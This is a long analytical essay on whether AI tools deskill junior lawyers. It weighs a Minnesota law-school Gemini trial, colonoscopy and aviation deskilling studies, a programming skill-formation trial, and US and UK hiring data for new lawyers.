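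Students who used AI wrote better first memos. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports an improvement of 50 to 70 percent. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, writing about the study, reports that the average student without AI was in the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI was in the 71st. The AI group also finished about nine minutes sooner.

The predicted harm didn't appear. The two groups scored almost the same on the closed-book questions, where they averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. On the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI, the students who had used AI earlier did better than the control group.

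The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources and ask Gemini for a synthesis, then read the sources themselves, check the synthesis against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial is therefore evidence about careful use. A junior lawyer with a deadline and nobody watching may skip the reading, and the trial doesn't show how that would affect her.

### Did the control group have enough time?

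Students without AI might have done badly on the second memo because they'd had to rush the first. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) made this objection, arguing that nobody could fully absorb unfamiliar law and write a memo about it in 75 minutes.

Schwarcz replied that the sources were 12 pages long and under 5,000 words, and that the memo was supposed to be only about 750 words. The researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and they had no motive to set it too low, since they expected the control group to do better. A college student reading at a typical 250 words a minute would finish the sources in 20 minutes. At half that speed, reading would take 40 minutes, leaving 35 for writing but little time to reread a difficult case.

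He also pointed out that the control group used an average of 69.46 of the 75 minutes, which he considers inconsistent with too little time. But an average that close to the limit suggests that many students worked until, or nearly until, the end, as they would if short of time. The researchers don't know how much of that time the students spent reading.

Schwarcz adds that they meant time to matter, because lawyers often work under pressure. That is a fair defence of the trial as a model of legal practice, but not as a model of training, because the slow reading Cline values might help only when a junior has a week to do it.

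### Better understanding or better notes?

Minnesota Law concludes that early access to AI "appeared to have strengthened, not weakened," the students' independent reasoning. Schwarcz thinks this clearly happened because AI helped the students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding after they lost access to AI. His evidence is that the AI group's advantage on the second memo disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first.

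But the students still had their first memos when they wrote the second. The typical first memo ranked at the 71st percentile in the AI group and the 25th in the control group. Having a better memo to work from would help a student even if they understood the law no better than anyone else.

Controlling for the quality of the first memo can't separate these explanations, because a good memo both shows understanding and serves as useful notes. Doing so also compares different kinds of students, since someone who writes a strong memo unaided is probably more capable than someone who needs Gemini to write an equally strong one.

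The closed-book questions are the better test of what the students themselves understood, and the AI group had no advantage on them. It did better only when the notes were available. That favours the notes explanation, though six questions are a crude measure. With about 50 students in each group, chance could hide a real difference of nearly half a question, or about 12 percent of the average score (a rough figure that treats the questions as independent and equally hard). AI use could therefore have modestly reduced or improved comprehension.

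Fatigue is another possible explanation. The AI group had spent less time, and probably less effort, on the first memo, so they may have been fresher when they started the second.

Even if notes explain the whole gain, the result counts against the prediction that AI users would not know what to do. The second memo had to cover the strengths and weaknesses of a client's position and answer the other side's arguments, on facts that Gemini had never been given. Nobody could do that just by copying out the rule. Lawyers also normally have their notes in front of them, so the source of the benefit may not matter much for everyday work.

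Understanding the sources matters for supervision. If Gemini had left out an exception to the rule, a student who understood the sources might have noticed when the client's facts seemed to call for it, while a student relying on the notes would probably have repeated the omission in the second memo. In this trial the AI invented no more than the students did, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, so there was little opportunity to see mistakes carry over.

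Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting the first memos before the second task, or by giving memos written by AI users to some of the control group. If those students did as well as the AI group, the benefit would come from the memos.

### A test a week later

Experiments outside law show that the explanation based on understanding is at least plausible. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write a short essay. About half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, notes or other resources, and another about a week later.

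The students who'd had access to AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher on the first test than the baseline of 56.3 percent. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A week later, the advantage was 0.27 standard deviations. Better notes can't explain the difference, because none of the students had notes.

The way students used ChatGPT may explain the gain. Forty-four percent used it to explain difficult concepts, and only 16 percent used it to draft their answers. Students with access spent 10 percent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. Contractor and Reyes warn that the effect could turn negative if students use AI to avoid effort.

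Students who'd had access to AI also cheated more on the test, which may have inflated their scores. And remembering facts about carbon capture is very different from judging whether a precedent fits a client's case. Still, this is better evidence than the Minnesota trial that people can learn from AI and keep what they learned.

### Strong memos that got worse

The last task in the Minnesota trial produced a less cheerful result. The researchers had expected that giving everyone Gemini to revise their second memo would improve everyone's work, with the biggest gains for the weakest. Weak memos did improve, but strong ones tended to get worse. *The evidence underneath* reports that students below the median gained nearly two points on average, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas that the best memos lost as many as eight. (One figure is an average and the other a worst case, so they don't mean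 that the losses were four times as large as the gains.)

Schwarcz suspects that tiredness was the cause. The students had been working for well over two hours and had 20 minutes left. In his own experience, he says, AI subtly changes a writer's wording and makes it less precise, and the writer may miss this because they already know what they meant.

A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose Gemini's memo scores 70 out of 100, and a tired student's final memo scores halfway between her own version and Gemini's. A memo worth 90 falls to 80, and a memo worth 40 rises to 55. The stronger student still scores higher, but by 25 points instead of 50. This fits Midwest Frontier AI's account, in which revision made the students more average without changing their overall ranking.

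If this explanation is right, AI that writes better than every student would improve every memo. Schwarcz says that even the high performers gained in the 2025 trial, which used stronger tools than GPT-4. But the levelling effect returned in 2026 with an even newer model, so he thinks something about revising finished work in a hurry also contributes. Today's models write better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so they may harm fewer students' work.

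Some of the levelling may have nothing to do with AI. Grading involves luck, and the memos with the highest scores are more likely than others to have been lucky. Suppose the average score is 50, and four-fifths of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. If a second grader marked the same memos, those that had scored 70 would average 66, and those that had scored 30 would average 34. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes strong work appear to decline and weak work appear to improve.

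All the students had Gemini for the revision task, so there was no group without AI to show how much of the change was due to luck and fatigue. The same doubt applies to the 2023 exams if the top students were those who did best on the first exam. Regression to the mean alone is a less plausible explanation for a loss as large as eight points, though the largest loss among about 100 memos is bound to include some bad luck.

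### Students as checkers of AI text

Revision comes closest in these trials to testing whether students can supervise AI, because each student had to decide which of Gemini's suggested changes to accept. A student who could reliably tell better wording from worse would reject the weaker suggestions, so her memo would not get worse. If strong memos really did get worse, their writers accepted changes they should have rejected.

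The students had two advantages in judging their drafts, since they had spent the afternoon on the topic and knew exactly what each sentence was supposed to mean. A junior lawyer checking an AI memo on an area of law she has never studied has neither advantage, but she may have more than 20 minutes, and she may find it easier to criticise someone else's draft than her own.

Average performance can hide this kind of failure. *The evidence underneath* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave at Wharton in which nearly 1,400 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI. Their accuracy rose 25 points when the AI was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, those effects would raise overall accuracy by 21 points (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15). But people would do worse than before on the one question in ten that the AI got wrong, and those are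 the only questions where a supervisor can improve on the AI's answer.

If AI makes associates' memos more similar in quality, the partner in charge learns less from them about who understands the law and who needs help. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas suggests a more revealing test: a lawyer who can't defend an argument to a sceptical partner or judge without going back to the tool hasn't yet mastered the reasoning. Schwarcz is hopeful that careful AI use would help juniors in such conversations, but the trial tested only multiple-choice answers and written memos.

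### Three hours and several years

Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, note that law schools promise to teach students to "think" like a lawyer over three years. The Minnesota trial lasted three hours and tested whether students understood one area of law well enough to use it the same day, while the three-year apprenticeship is supposed to make them better at learning any area.

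A trial like this could miss a small but important effect on that general ability. With 50 students in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation. Suppose writing one memo unaided adds a twentieth of a standard deviation to a junior's skill. Nobody would notice the loss of that gain, but if the gains add up and don't fade, forty memos would add two standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the top 2 percent. Small benefits from good AI explanations could accumulate in the same way.

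The trial also leaves most of Cline's argument untested. It only partly tests her argument about drafting, because the AI group still wrote the second memo alone and so got some of the practice she fears they would lose. The researchers supplied all five sources, so no student had to search an unfamiliar body of cases. The trial also didn't measure whether students knew how strong the client's position was. Researchers could add that with little extra work by asking each student for the odds that a court would side with the client and comparing the answers with those of experienced lawyers.

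Another commenter on Leiter Reports distinguishes applying a known legal framework, as these students did, from working out a framework when none is given, as when advising a client whose problem is partly emotional and partly strategic. AI could help with the first kind of reasoning and still weaken the second. The commenter sees a hint of this in the decline of the best memos, but that is weak evidence.

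The students had also completed at least a year of law school before the trial. Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year courses and gives closed-book exams, because he thinks students need to learn to question an argument before they can question an AI's. He says he has no data for this, but his caution about beginners is notable because he co-wrote the most encouraging study of AI and legal reasoning. He considers the loss of long-term skills the biggest risk, and his trial couldn't measure it.

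To measure AI's long-term effect on lawyers' skills, researchers would have to follow new associates for two or three years. Some teams would draft unaided before consulting AI, and others would start from AI drafts. Everyone would take regular tests without AI, which should cover both writing and finding errors planted in AI-written memos. Schwarcz says he hasn't been able to pay even 100 practising lawyers for three hours. Large firms could run such a trial much more cheaply because they already employ the associates, but he suspects many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development.

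## Deskilling studies in medicine, aviation and programming

Nobody has followed lawyers for years to see whether using AI makes them worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from other fields that already had a way to score people's work. Some of it concerns experts losing skills (deskilling), and some concerns beginners never developing them (never-skilling).

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

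During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145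 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors found no adenomas in about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would have caught before. They don't seem to have become worse at finding the most dangerous growths. They still found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, and the number of cancers they found went from six to eight. But these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate decline.

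### Did AI cause the drop?

AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra work may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The waiting-list patients may also have been healthier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy.

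The results for colonoscopies with AI are open to the same doubt. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. The centres' overall detection rate fell from 28 to 24 percent, even though AI was used for about half of the patients. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI only partly made up for it, or heavier workloads or different patients may have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and add that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

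Luck probably explains part of the pattern. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest before AI. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Regression to the mean could produce that pattern, but it would also have raised rates at the centres that started low, and rates fell at all four.

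Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the drop. The endoscopists performed 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the second period, only 18 percent fewer than in the first, and that count excludes each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived. If AI caused the drop, it more likely changed how they examined the colon. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, as if waiting for it to mark something. That would be a bad habit rather than a lost skill. Osmani also thinks a change of habits may be more plausible than veterans losing their skill in three months.

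### A trial that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. (A polyp is any such growth, whether or not it is an adenoma.)

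| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, those doctors did about as well without it afterwards as they had at the start. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed.

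This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group also had about 17 months more practice by then, which might have improved their unassisted work enough to cancel out any harm from AI.

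The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which is consistent with deskilling being a bad habit. They also describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

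An October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence about deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So the medical evidence for deskilling is currently a single before-and-after comparison with several competing explanations. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

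### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so researchers have had longer to look for its effects. In *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010), Ebbatson and colleagues compared how well airline pilots flew by hand with how much hand flying they had done recently. They found that how pilots moved the controls was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently.

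In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach to a runway by hand. Those with more current practice tended to fly it more precisely. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite this study as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But the study compared different pilots at one time, not the same pilots before and after they flew less by hand. Pilots who enjoy manual flying may practise more and also be better at it.

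In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control of the plane was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and the researchers had no earlier scores for the pilots. The result is still worrying for lawyers, because their work consists almost entirely of thinking.

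### Surgical trainees and the robot

The best evidence about beginners who no longer get to take part in the work comes from surgery. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, observed surgical training at five sites for two years and interviewed surgeons from 13 leading American teaching hospitals. He published the results in *Shadow Learning* (2019).

In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way and takes on more of the operation over time. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, so the trainee mostly watches. The robot isn't a form of AI and doesn't operate by itself, but it limits trainees' learning because the surgeon no longer needs their help.

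Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which left them with less general training. They rehearsed away from the operating table, for instance with videos and simulators. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals mostly tolerated these practices.

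Shadow learning is a poor model for training a profession. It produced too few surgeons and trained them narrowly, and unsupervised beginners can hurt patients. Fieldwork like Beane's can explain how trainees lost practice, but it can't measure how much skill they lost. Trainees who sought out extra practice may also have been more talented or determined to begin with.

### Programmers learning a new library

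*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of learning on the job, run as part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution, while the other half could only search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

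The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

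The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that matters most for supervising AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group, which worked without AI, ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for programmers using AI. Many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz would test.

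The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
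| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 percent, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 percent, about the same as the control group. People who had AI write the code and then questioned it worked much like those who only had it write the code, but took a few more minutes to understand the result. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it.

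But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. People who already half understand a topic find it easier to ask good questions about it, while those who are lost may keep asking the AI to fix things. The 86 percent figure is also unreliable because it comes from only two people. A better test would randomly assign people to each way of using AI.

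Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Because they were new only to Trio, they were more like an experienced associate handling a first bankruptcy than a new law graduate. They also had little reason to learn, since they were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible. The trial lasted about an hour, and nobody tested them again.

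Participants used GPT-4o, now an old model, and had to ask it for help in a chat window. Today's coding agents can do the whole job with much less involvement from the programmer. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further. But someone with a better agent may have less need to know Trio.

### Two days later, and a whole course later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether the loss lasts a little longer. They had 55 computer science students write three short programs using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89 percent to the web search group's 69. But they scored lower on questions about the work, with 41 percent to 53 immediately afterwards and 39 to 52 two days later.

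Some of those questions were about details of the code the students had submitted. A student who didn't write the code would naturally remember less of it, but might still be just as good at writing the next program. The ChatGPT users considered 45 percent of their answers their own, compared with 81 percent in the other group. That is a concern for supervision if it means people feel less responsible for checking the code, but the experiment didn't test this.

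The average result from longer courses is more reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They scored 0.06 standard deviations lower in studies that banned AI from the exam (with a confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher) and 0.76 higher in studies that let them keep using it.

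So the average course did much less harm, if any, than Shen and Tamkin found in a one-hour session. One explanation is that students on a course have time to go back over what they missed, and a teacher who decides how they use AI. Another is that many of these studies didn't control who actually used AI, which could hide an effect in either direction. Only four of the ten were true experiments. Results also varied so much that the average of about zero could include some courses where AI helped and others where it hurt.

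Exams without AI can at least distinguish the two kinds of student. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), an economic study of competitive programmers, used practice records as a clue to who was using AI, looking at signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among newer programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose records shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better in it. This doesn't mean AI practice helps the average programmer, because people who let AI do their practice for them may never have qualified for the contest, so the results may cover only those whom AI practice had helped.

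### Remedies people have tried

Aviation has done the most to keep people in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Three years later, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had no good way to tell how often they did. Mandatory rules, however, require American airline pilots to make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days and to pass regular checks, often in simulators, where examiners can safely simulate an engine failure.

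It is hard to say how much these rules help because they apply to every airline, so there is no comparable group of pilots without them. The link between recent practice and better flying suggests that practice requirements do some good. Casner's results suggest that these requirements should cover navigation and diagnosis as well as handling the controls. The medical research that Gan and Gan cite gives firmer support for simulation.

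In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off and that hospitals measure performance separately with and without it. They suggest that doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may be putting more into other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless unless the doctors have to work without AI or notice when it is wrong.

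Nobody has tested this plan, but the Polish results give reason to doubt it. Those endoscopists had no AI for almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period, which is far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If AI did make them worse, regularly switching it off wasn't enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better than just working without AI, because a doctor who misses an adenoma in routine work usually doesn't find out.

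People may also cheat. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and firmer warnings reduced that only to about 25 percent. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens. Law firm associates asked to draft one memo a month unaided would face the same temptation, with a partner waiting for the memo.

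Withdrawing AI in stages is another plausible remedy, but none of these studies tested it. The Norwegian trial removed the AI all at once, and the less experienced doctors kept no clear benefit from having used it.

### How law compares

These fields differ from law in ways that affect both how quickly skills might fade and how soon anyone would notice.

| | Colonoscopy | Airline flying | Programming | Law |
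|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon do mistakes show? | Often years later, if a missed growth becomes cancer | Usually within seconds | Often when the code runs, though some flaws surface much later | Often months or years later, or never |
| Can anyone measure skill? | Yes, by detection rates | Yes, by how precisely pilots fly and respond to failures | Partly, by tests and coding tasks | Well for document review, poorly for advice and strategy |
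| Can people practise in simulation? | Partly | Yes, very realistically | Easily, since practice code is real code | Research and drafting easily, clients and negotiations less well |
| Does a regulator require practice or testing? | Quality targets exist, but not for practice without AI | Yes, both, repeatedly | Generally no | An entrance exam, then mostly course attendance |

Lawyers get worse feedback on their mistakes than doctors, pilots or programmers do. A programmer who misunderstands the Python library Trio gets an error message, but a lawyer who leaves an exception out of a contract may find out six years later, when the other side relies on the omission, or may never find out because no dispute arises. If AI produces a draft that the partner doesn't need to correct, the junior lawyer also loses the quick feedback those corrections would have given.

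Lawyers also cannot safely judge their own skills, so a survey asking associates whether AI has hurt theirs would be weak evidence. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 157 first-year medical students who practised on virtual patients, in which at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done. It also cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and left their confidence a poor guide to whether they were right.

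Measurement is the easiest of the four gaps to close, at least for document review. Each year, a firm could mix documents that experts have already judged into those its reviewers read without AI. It would need roughly 900 responsive documents each time to have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 75 to 69 percent, which is about the size of the Polish drop (assuming that reviewers' mistakes on different documents are independent). That is feasible for a large firm but not for one associate. Contract review could use planted errors in the same way, but nobody has an equally simple score for whether a lawyer gave a client good advice.

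### Which findings might apply to lawyers

Beane's study of surgeons is probably the closest parallel to legal work. He argues that beginners learn because experts need their help, which isn't specific to surgery. A partner who can get a usable memo from AI in five minutes has the same reason to leave out an associate as a surgeon at a robotic console has to leave out a trainee. But a law firm can involve the associate again without risking a patient's life, for example by having the partner and associate both mark up the AI's draft, though this takes partners' time, which was already scarce.

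The programming trial's findings probably apply to lawyers who take on an unfamiliar subject in a hurry. The Minnesota trial found no such harm in law students, but those students were told to check the AI's summary against the sources, while the programmers were told to be quick. How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. If so, the risk is greatest at firms where juniors have a deadline and no reason to ask the AI follow-up questions.

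The colonoscopy result is harder to apply, because watching a screen for small growths resembles proofreading or document review more than legal argument. It does suggest that in contract review, a lawyer who gets used to software highlighting risky clauses may read the rest of the contract less carefully, and may remain less careful when the software is off. The Norwegian trial suggests that this habit may pass, but a lawyer who uses the software every day has no break in which that could happen.

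## Hiring data and surveys on junior lawyers

Some of the economic models predict fewer training posts for junior lawyers, and others predict worse ones. So far, counts of new lawyers have dipped in the United States, changed little in England and Wales, and grown in Scotland and Ireland.

### The American class of 2025

The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), an American association of legal careers professionals, surveys each year's law graduates about ten months after they finish. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Employment for the Class of 2025* that 92.8 percent of that class had jobs, the second-highest rate on record. But the number of jobs fell by 7.7 percent, to 32,619. The rate stayed high because the class was 7.0 percent smaller. The number of jobs matters more than the rate for the future supply of supervisors.

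In *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, Leipold breaks down the fall of about 2,700 jobs by employer. The federal government hired about 410 fewer graduates after the Trump administration froze hiring in January 2025. Public interest organisations, many of which had lost federal money, hired about 475 fewer. Law firms hired about 940 fewer, and the rest of the fall was in business, court clerkships and other jobs. So roughly a third of the fall has an obvious political cause, and another third was at law firms, where AI is the more plausible cause.

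Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before. That was their first drop since the class of 2014, but they still hired about two-thirds more graduates than they did from that class. Their share of all graduates barely changed (18.2 percent, compared with 18.3). A shortage of candidates probably didn't limit their hiring, because they pay a median starting salary of $225,000, according to NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026), and can outbid almost every other employer.

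Gray asks whether this is a correction after several unusually good years or a structural change partly driven by generative AI. Other causes could explain a drop of this size. Law firms also cut entry-level hiring in 2010, after the financial crisis, and in 2015, while adjusting to earlier technology and cheaper competitors. ABA Journal's *Record-setting employment rate for class of 2024 law grads comes with asterisk* reports that the class of 2024, despite its record employment rate, found nearly 1,800 fewer jobs than the class of 2007.

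### When firms made these decisions

Most large American firms hire almost all their new lawyers through summer programmes for second-year law students, according to the Law School Admission Council's *2025 1L Class*. Nearly every summer associate gets an offer to return after graduation, so a firm largely decides how many lawyers to hire about two years before those lawyers start. NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026) gives the average size of these summer classes.

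| Main recruiting year | Summer at the firm | Average class per office | Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 10 | 2023 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 10 | 2024 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 9 | 2025 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 8 | 2026 |

Firms therefore chose most of their recruits from the class of 2025 during 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. They chose the next group in 2024, before the tests in which AI tools matched practising lawyers on most well-defined tasks. Firms may have acted on what they expected AI to do, but the recent end of a post-pandemic hiring boom is a simpler explanation.

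Recruiting probably didn't get worse in 2025, which suggests that AI wasn't yet replacing junior lawyers on a large scale. Total offers for summer 2026 rose by 0.4 percent, and students accepted 52 percent of them, up from about 49 percent. If the same offices answered the survey in both years, about 6 percent more students accepted a place. The gains weren't evenly spread, since the median office made only four offers, the fewest on record.

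Large-firm hiring will probably fall again with the class of 2026, because its summer classes were about a tenth smaller than the previous year's. At the largest firms, they were the smallest since 2012, as Leipold notes in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown*. The class of 2028 is the largest to enter American law schools in 13 years, so the employment rate could fall even if firms keep training as many people as they do now.

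Leipold also writes that uncertainty about AI has caused a significant contraction in hiring at large firms, but he does not measure this. Firms disagree about what to do. Legal Cheek's *White-collar jobpocalypse?* reports that Latham & Watkins is expanding its American summer programme from 122 students to about 170 in 2027. The figures on partners' and associates' hours from late 2025 also showed that large firms were relying on associates more than ever.

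AI may not have saved law firms much work yet. *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026) describes a survey by the accountants PwC of Britain's 100 largest law firms. Two-thirds had adopted AI, but only 8 percent reported making money from it. The firms estimated that it could eventually save 18 percent of the hours they bill.

An 18 percent saving in hours could still greatly reduce juniors' work. At the average firm in the American figures, associates work 1.55 hours for every hour a partner works. If nobody else billed time and the whole saving came out of associates' hours, they would lose about 30 percent of their work.

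### Training places in Britain and Ireland

In England and Wales, most solicitors have qualified through a two-year training contract, a paid post at a firm or another employer. Legal Cheek, a news site for law students and junior lawyers, counts the places that firms advertise. In its latest count, the total across 109 firms fell 1.7 percent, from 2,593 to 2,549. Twenty-five firms added places, 24 cut them and 60 made no change. Linklaters' cut from 100 places to 60 accounts for nearly all of the net fall.

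Legal Cheek largely attributes the big cuts to solicitor apprenticeships, six-year programmes that take people straight from school. But Linklaters takes too few apprentices to explain most of its cut. It takes about six a year, so it will have roughly 40 by the time the first ones qualify, and Legal Cheek treats them as filling the gap. Those 40 would be recruited over six years, though, whereas the firm has cut 40 places from a single year's intake. At these rates, Linklaters would train about six more solicitors a year through apprenticeships and 40 fewer through the route it cut. The firm says only that it reviews its plans regularly and that intake varies, so the cause of the cut remains unclear.

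The longer trend is steadier. Legal Cheek's *Exclusive research reveals training contract numbers remain stable* follows 67 City firms that offered 1,961 places in the 2019 recruiting cycle, 2,267 at the peak in 2024 and 2,093 in 2026. An earlier slump, long before generative AI, was much deeper. Collins's *Rise in number of training contracts* (2016) reports that training contracts across England and Wales fell by a fifth, from a record 6,303 in 2008 to 5,001 by 2013–14.

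The number of people qualifying as solicitors has also risen. *Education and training* (2026), from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), shows 6,786 new solicitors in 2017/18 and 9,601 in 2023/24. Some of that growth came from people who were already lawyers, many of them from other countries. Excluding them, the number rose from about 6,000 to 7,800. The total then levelled off. The SRA's *Breakdown of routes to admission* shows 9,677 new solicitors in the year to September 2024 and 9,698 in the year to September 2025. But most people who qualified in 2025 had started training by 2023, so any effect of AI on admissions will take time to appear.

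Scotland counts trainees as they start, which is more useful here. It had a record 796 new trainees in 2024–25, up from 764 a year earlier (Scottish Legal News, *Trainee solicitor record broken again as growth continues*). In Ireland, 581 trainee solicitors started in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024 (LSRA, the Irish legal regulator, *Pathways to the Professions report shows growing numbers entering and qualifying*).

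### Cuts that firms linked to AI

Axios mentions job cuts at Clifford Chance in its article on junior lawyers, but those cuts fell on support staff. Szaniszlo's *Clifford Chance to cut 50 London support roles* reports that the firm told back-office staff in London that about 50 jobs would go. The firm reportedly gave AI as one reason, along with lower demand for some business services and more work at its support centres in Poland and India. In Legal Cheek's latest count, Clifford Chance still advertised 100 training places, the same as the year before.

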